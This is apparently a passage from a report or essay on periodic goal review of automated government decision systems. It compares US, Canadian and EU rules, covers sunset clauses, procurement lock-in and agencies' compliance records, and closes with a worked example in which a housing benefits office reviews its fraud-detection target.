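US federal agencies have to say more about purpose under M-25-21, a memorandum the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. Its rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people. The memorandum lists detecting benefit fraud among the uses presumed to be high-impact. The agency must state the system's intended purpose and its expected benefit compared with existing processes, and consider the effects of not using AI. An independent reviewer within the agency comments, and a named official signs to accept the risk.

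That comparison could lead an agency to reconsider its goal, but the reviewer works for the same agency head as the people who want the system. The reviewer can identify "concerns or gaps" but can't block the system.

| | Canada | European Union | US federal agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the assessment covers on purpose | Reasons for automating | How use fits the intended purpose | Purpose, and benefit over existing processes |
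| When officials repeat it | On a schedule, and when function or scope changes | When the user thinks something has changed | On a schedule, and after significant modifications |
| Systems that follow only human-written rules | Included | Generally excluded | Excluded |
| Start of the duty | April 2020 for new systems | December 2027 | April 2026 |

Excluding written rules is a serious weakness of the American requirements. Michigan's MiDAS and Australia's Robodebt caused harm by applying rules written by people. A federal agency that built something similar today could fall outside the requirements altogether, although it would still have to obey other laws.

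### Dates, triggers and expiry

Periodic reapproval requires someone to give approval again at set intervals. Canada has moved towards this. Its 2023 directive told departments to review and update their assessments on a schedule, and under the current version they must "review, approve and update" them. A new approval gives a senior official a chance to ask whether the reasons for automating still hold. The Government of Canada suggests more frequent reviews when a system affects many people or its surroundings change quickly, but lets each department set the interval.

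Other reviews start with a trigger. Canadian and American officials must reassess a system after a significant change to it. Under the American rules, this includes a change in its purpose. This is sensible for an audit, since old test results may no longer apply. It works less well for reviewing a goal, because a system can stop suiting its purpose even if nobody changes it. A new housing law or a steep rise in rents should also trigger a review, as should evidence that the office underpays more people than it overpays.

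A rule triggered by modification can even discourage change. The EU's rules for high-risk systems such as credit scoring were to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, published on 24 July according to the Future of Privacy Forum (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that systems already on the market by then will be covered only if somebody substantially modifies them, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The Act's definition of substantial modification includes some changes to a system's intended purpose. A bank that changes the purpose of its old credit score may therefore take on duties it would avoid by leaving the score alone.

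A system with an expiry date stops unless somebody renews it. This reverses the usual burden, because its supporters have to make the case for keeping it. American states began trying the idea on whole agencies in 1976, when Colorado passed the first general "sunset" law. Several states later dropped or suspended their laws, partly because the reviews took a lot of time and led to few closures.

None of the main AI rules makes a system expire on a set date. Article 27 requires an organisation to state how long it intends to use a system, but not to stop using it then. The American rules come closer, because an agency must discontinue a high-impact use that doesn't meet the minimum requirements, and officials who waive a requirement must certify every year that the waiver is still valid. M-25-21 also includes a sunset clause, but it applies to the council of officials who coordinate AI policy.

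Whoever writes an expiry clause has to decide what happens if nobody acts. If a program that pays housing supplements lapsed, tenants would lose their rent money. If only the program's fraud checks lapsed, tenants would still be paid, and the office would have a strong reason to hold its review on time. Expiry is therefore better suited to the part of a system that takes things away from people.

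### Evidence from outside the system

A reviewer who has only the system's records will probably approve the system, since selective observation and self-fulfilling predictions can both make a bad target look successful. A standing comparison group provides other evidence. For example, the benefits office could set aside 20 randomly chosen claims a month and have an investigator check them thoroughly, whatever their scores. After a year it would have 240 cases showing which mistakes occur among all tenants. Analysts can do this without special authority. The results can inform a review, but they will start one only if someone has agreed in advance which result would do so.

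If staff decide some claims without the software, the office keeps people who know how to do the work, which makes it easier to stop using the software later. Michigan's unemployment agency failed to keep such people.

Public registers help outsiders find systems worth questioning. US agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses at least once a year. Canada has published an early version of a federal register, and the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* describes how officials compiled it from impact assessments, access-to-information requests and answers to parliamentary questions. The government apparently had no complete list of its own systems. A register entry would be more useful for goal review if it listed the target, the official who can change it and the date of the next review.

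Participation brings in people who know what the records leave out. American agencies must give users and the public a way to comment on high-impact AI "where appropriate", and OMB suggests hearings, surveys and usability tests. Comments about a confusing form will improve the form without reopening the question of the system's goal. Consultation can reopen that question only if the people consulted can discuss the goal and someone with authority replies.

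The results of participation also need interpreting. In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) want institutions to use software that collects and compares the considered views of the people they affect. They acknowledge that combining many people's preferences into one decision requires some rule, and they take no firm position on which rule is right. If most taxpayers want stricter checks and most tenants want fuller payments, the result depends on how the benefits office weighs the two groups.

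Finally, the people who choose a measure shouldn't be the people it makes look good. The director of the benefits office chose to count overpayments and also reports the number found. An outside statistician could choose the measures for the review, and the ministry could judge the results. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) makes a similar proposal and also recommends extra steps before approval so that officials look at the underlying records and don't simply sign a polished draft. Niu finds that governments with more administrative capacity and digitisation had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, using data from many countries between 2016 and 2024. Niu suspects that these governments handle failures internally, out of public view. But they may simply have fewer failures, and counts of public incidents are consistent with either explanation.

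### A contract the office can leave

A review has little effect if the supplier can charge any price to act on its findings. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) tells US agencies to write licences that avoid vendor lock-in and to ensure they can use the components needed to run and monitor a system for as long as necessary. According to JD Supra, a legal news site, the memorandum also recommends terms on data and model portability, knowledge transfer, and price transparency. The rules also apply when an agency exercises an option to renew or extend an older contract, so agencies can use renewals to fix bad terms.

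Canada's 2023 directive instead required departments using proprietary software to receive every released version and keep the right to test it, or have outsiders test it, for an audit or investigation. That would help a reviewer find out what the software's target is, but it wouldn't cover the cost of changing the target.

The freedom to leave usually costs extra. Suppose a supplier charges 60,000 euros a year under a seven-year contract that the office cannot end early, or 75,000 a year if the office can leave at the end of any year. Staying for all seven years costs 420,000 under the fixed contract and 525,000 under the flexible one. If the office wants to leave after two years, it pays 150,000 under the flexible contract but still owes the full 420,000 under the fixed one. Counting only fees, the flexible contract is cheaper on average if the chance of wanting to leave after two years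 is above 28 per cent (105,000 divided by 375,000). Counting the harm to tenants from keeping a bad system would lower that figure.

### What institutions did when the rules arrived

US federal agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the rules for high-impact AI or stop using the systems that didn't comply. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the required information for 90 deployed uses, and had retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued any use that didn't comply. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had published no update and didn't reply to FedScoop.

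Some agencies removed the duty by reclassifying their systems. The Department of Energy reclassified its two deployed high-impact uses as not high-impact. Both were versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant. The Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system. These decisions may have been right, since an AI office assistant rarely determines anyone's rights. But the agency that would have to do the work also decides whether it is necessary. NASA said its one high-impact use had the proper safeguards, although its inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished.

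New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, gives private employers similar discretion over automated hiring tools. Employers using a covered tool must have it independently audited for bias every year, publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.75. The law sets no ratio at which an employer must stop using the tool, and doesn't require evidence that the tool picks people who are good at the job.

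For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the required documents. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The remaining employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An outsider therefore can't tell an employer that is ignoring the law from one that has no covered tool. City officials did little to find out which employers were breaking the law. In December 2025 New York State's comptroller reported that the city had checked 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

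The failure of the New York law suggests that a goal review needs clear rules about when it applies, and somebody other than the system's owner to enforce them. The law requires an audit rather than a goal review, so its failure can't prove that goal reviews would fail.

There is much less evidence on whether reviews change goals. Canada's directive, which the government must review at regular intervals and amended in 2021, 2023 and 2025, is an encouraging example of a related kind. *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, by Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, listed departments' reasons for automation among the problems to address, and the 2023 update added questions about those reasons to the impact assessment. The fixed schedule brought the problem to people who had the power to act on it. However, they were revising their own policy, which is easier than getting an agency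 to give up a target that its budget depends on.

### The case against reopening a goal

Reviews take up time that staff could spend helping people. Canada used to require a review of its directive every six months, but the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat found that this caused "policy and operational challenges", and the interval is now two years. For the benefits office, suppose a review takes 800 hours of work at 40 euros an hour. It would cost 32,000 euros, or about 10,700 a year if done every three years. If the average supplement is 250 euros a month, the office pays out 3 million euros a year, and reviews add about a third of one per cent to that. The percentage would be far smaller in a national programme, because a random sample of a few hundred claims gives nearly the same precision for a million households as for a thousand. Cost is therefore a better argument against reviewing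 every small tool than against reviewing a large benefits system.

People also need rules to be stable. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* points out that inconsistent decisions stop people from making plans, and a tenant who signs a year's lease is relying on this year's supplement. If every review might cut payments, tenants could reasonably prefer to keep an imperfect goal. Most of this harm comes from sudden changes, which an institution can avoid by announcing review dates in advance and temporarily protecting current claimants. The objection to reviewing the goal is stronger when a review could remove a right altogether. In that case, reviews should cover only how an office serves the goal set in law, and the legislature should decide the goal itself.

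Suppliers and finance departments can also dominate a review, because they have the staff to attend every meeting, while underpaid tenants may not know that they are underpaid. Dedyaev's ratchet implies that, under budget pressure, reviews will tend to make welfare systems harsher. Goal review does not in itself prevent this. Requiring evidence about underpayments and publishing the reasons for a decision would make a one-sided result easier to challenge, but a government determined to save money could still choose it openly.

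Reviews are most likely to fail because nobody takes them seriously. Officials copy last year's answers, a manager signs, and the system gains a certificate that makes it harder to criticise. Green's complaint about human oversight, that a weak safeguard can make a bad system easier to adopt, also applies here. One check is to publish how often reviews lead to a change. If many reviews in a row led to none, the goals might all be sound, but an outsider would have good reason to repeat one of the reviews.

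### One full review

The benefits office's seven-year contract requires a year's notice to end, so the ministry that funds the office schedules a review for the start of the sixth year. The ministry's head of housing makes the decision. She can change the office's target and procedures but not the law. A tenants' adviser, a tribunal member and a statistician from another agency advise her. The director answers questions but has no vote.

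The reviewers begin with the law's purpose, which is to relieve hardship. When they ask why the system looks only for overpayments, the director mentions the newspaper story about cheating. Nobody can point to a later decision to keep that target.

In the months before the review, an investigator checked 200 randomly chosen claims and found 20 overpaid and 30 underpaid. Across all 1,000 households, this suggests about 100 overpayments and 150 underpayments, though the number of underpayments could easily be 45 higher or lower. Underpaid households lose an average of 60 euros a month, so tenants are missing about 108,000 euros a year.

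The office has also run a trial on its flagged claims. Of 100 tenants whose payments it suspended during an investigation, 24 were behind with their rent six months later, compared with 12 of the 100 it kept paying. The tenants' adviser asks about people who qualify but never apply. The office has no files on them, so the head of housing orders a survey and records the question as unanswered.

The statistician then sets out what the office could do with the 600 hours it spends each year checking 200 claims:

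| Claims checked | Overpayments found | Underpayments found |
|---|---|---|
| The 200 with scores of 20 or more, as now | 60 | None sought |
| 200 at random | 20 | 30 |
| The 50 with the highest scores and 150 of the others at random | 41 | 22 |

The ministry's finance officer objects to the mixed option. The average overpayment is 600 euros, so the office would recover 11,400 euros less than it does now and have to pay almost 16,000 euros more to underpaid tenants. Its performance on the existing measure would fall by about a third. The head of housing accepts these figures but chooses the mixed option anyway, because the law exists to relieve hardship and the money belongs to the tenants. She publishes her reasons together with the objection. If the random check had found four underpayments instead of 30, she might well have kept the old target.

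The director ends automatic suspensions the same day, and staff start phoning tenants whose claims look wrong. The new target is any payment that is wrong by more than 200 euros a year in either direction. The analysts can't train a reliable model on 30 underpayments, so they record the correct payment for every claim investigators check and wait until they have more examples. The ministry tells the supplier it will renew the contract only if the office can export its records and change the target without a fee.

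The decision lasts for three years, or until parliament changes the housing law. If nobody renews it by then, the checks stop and the payments continue.
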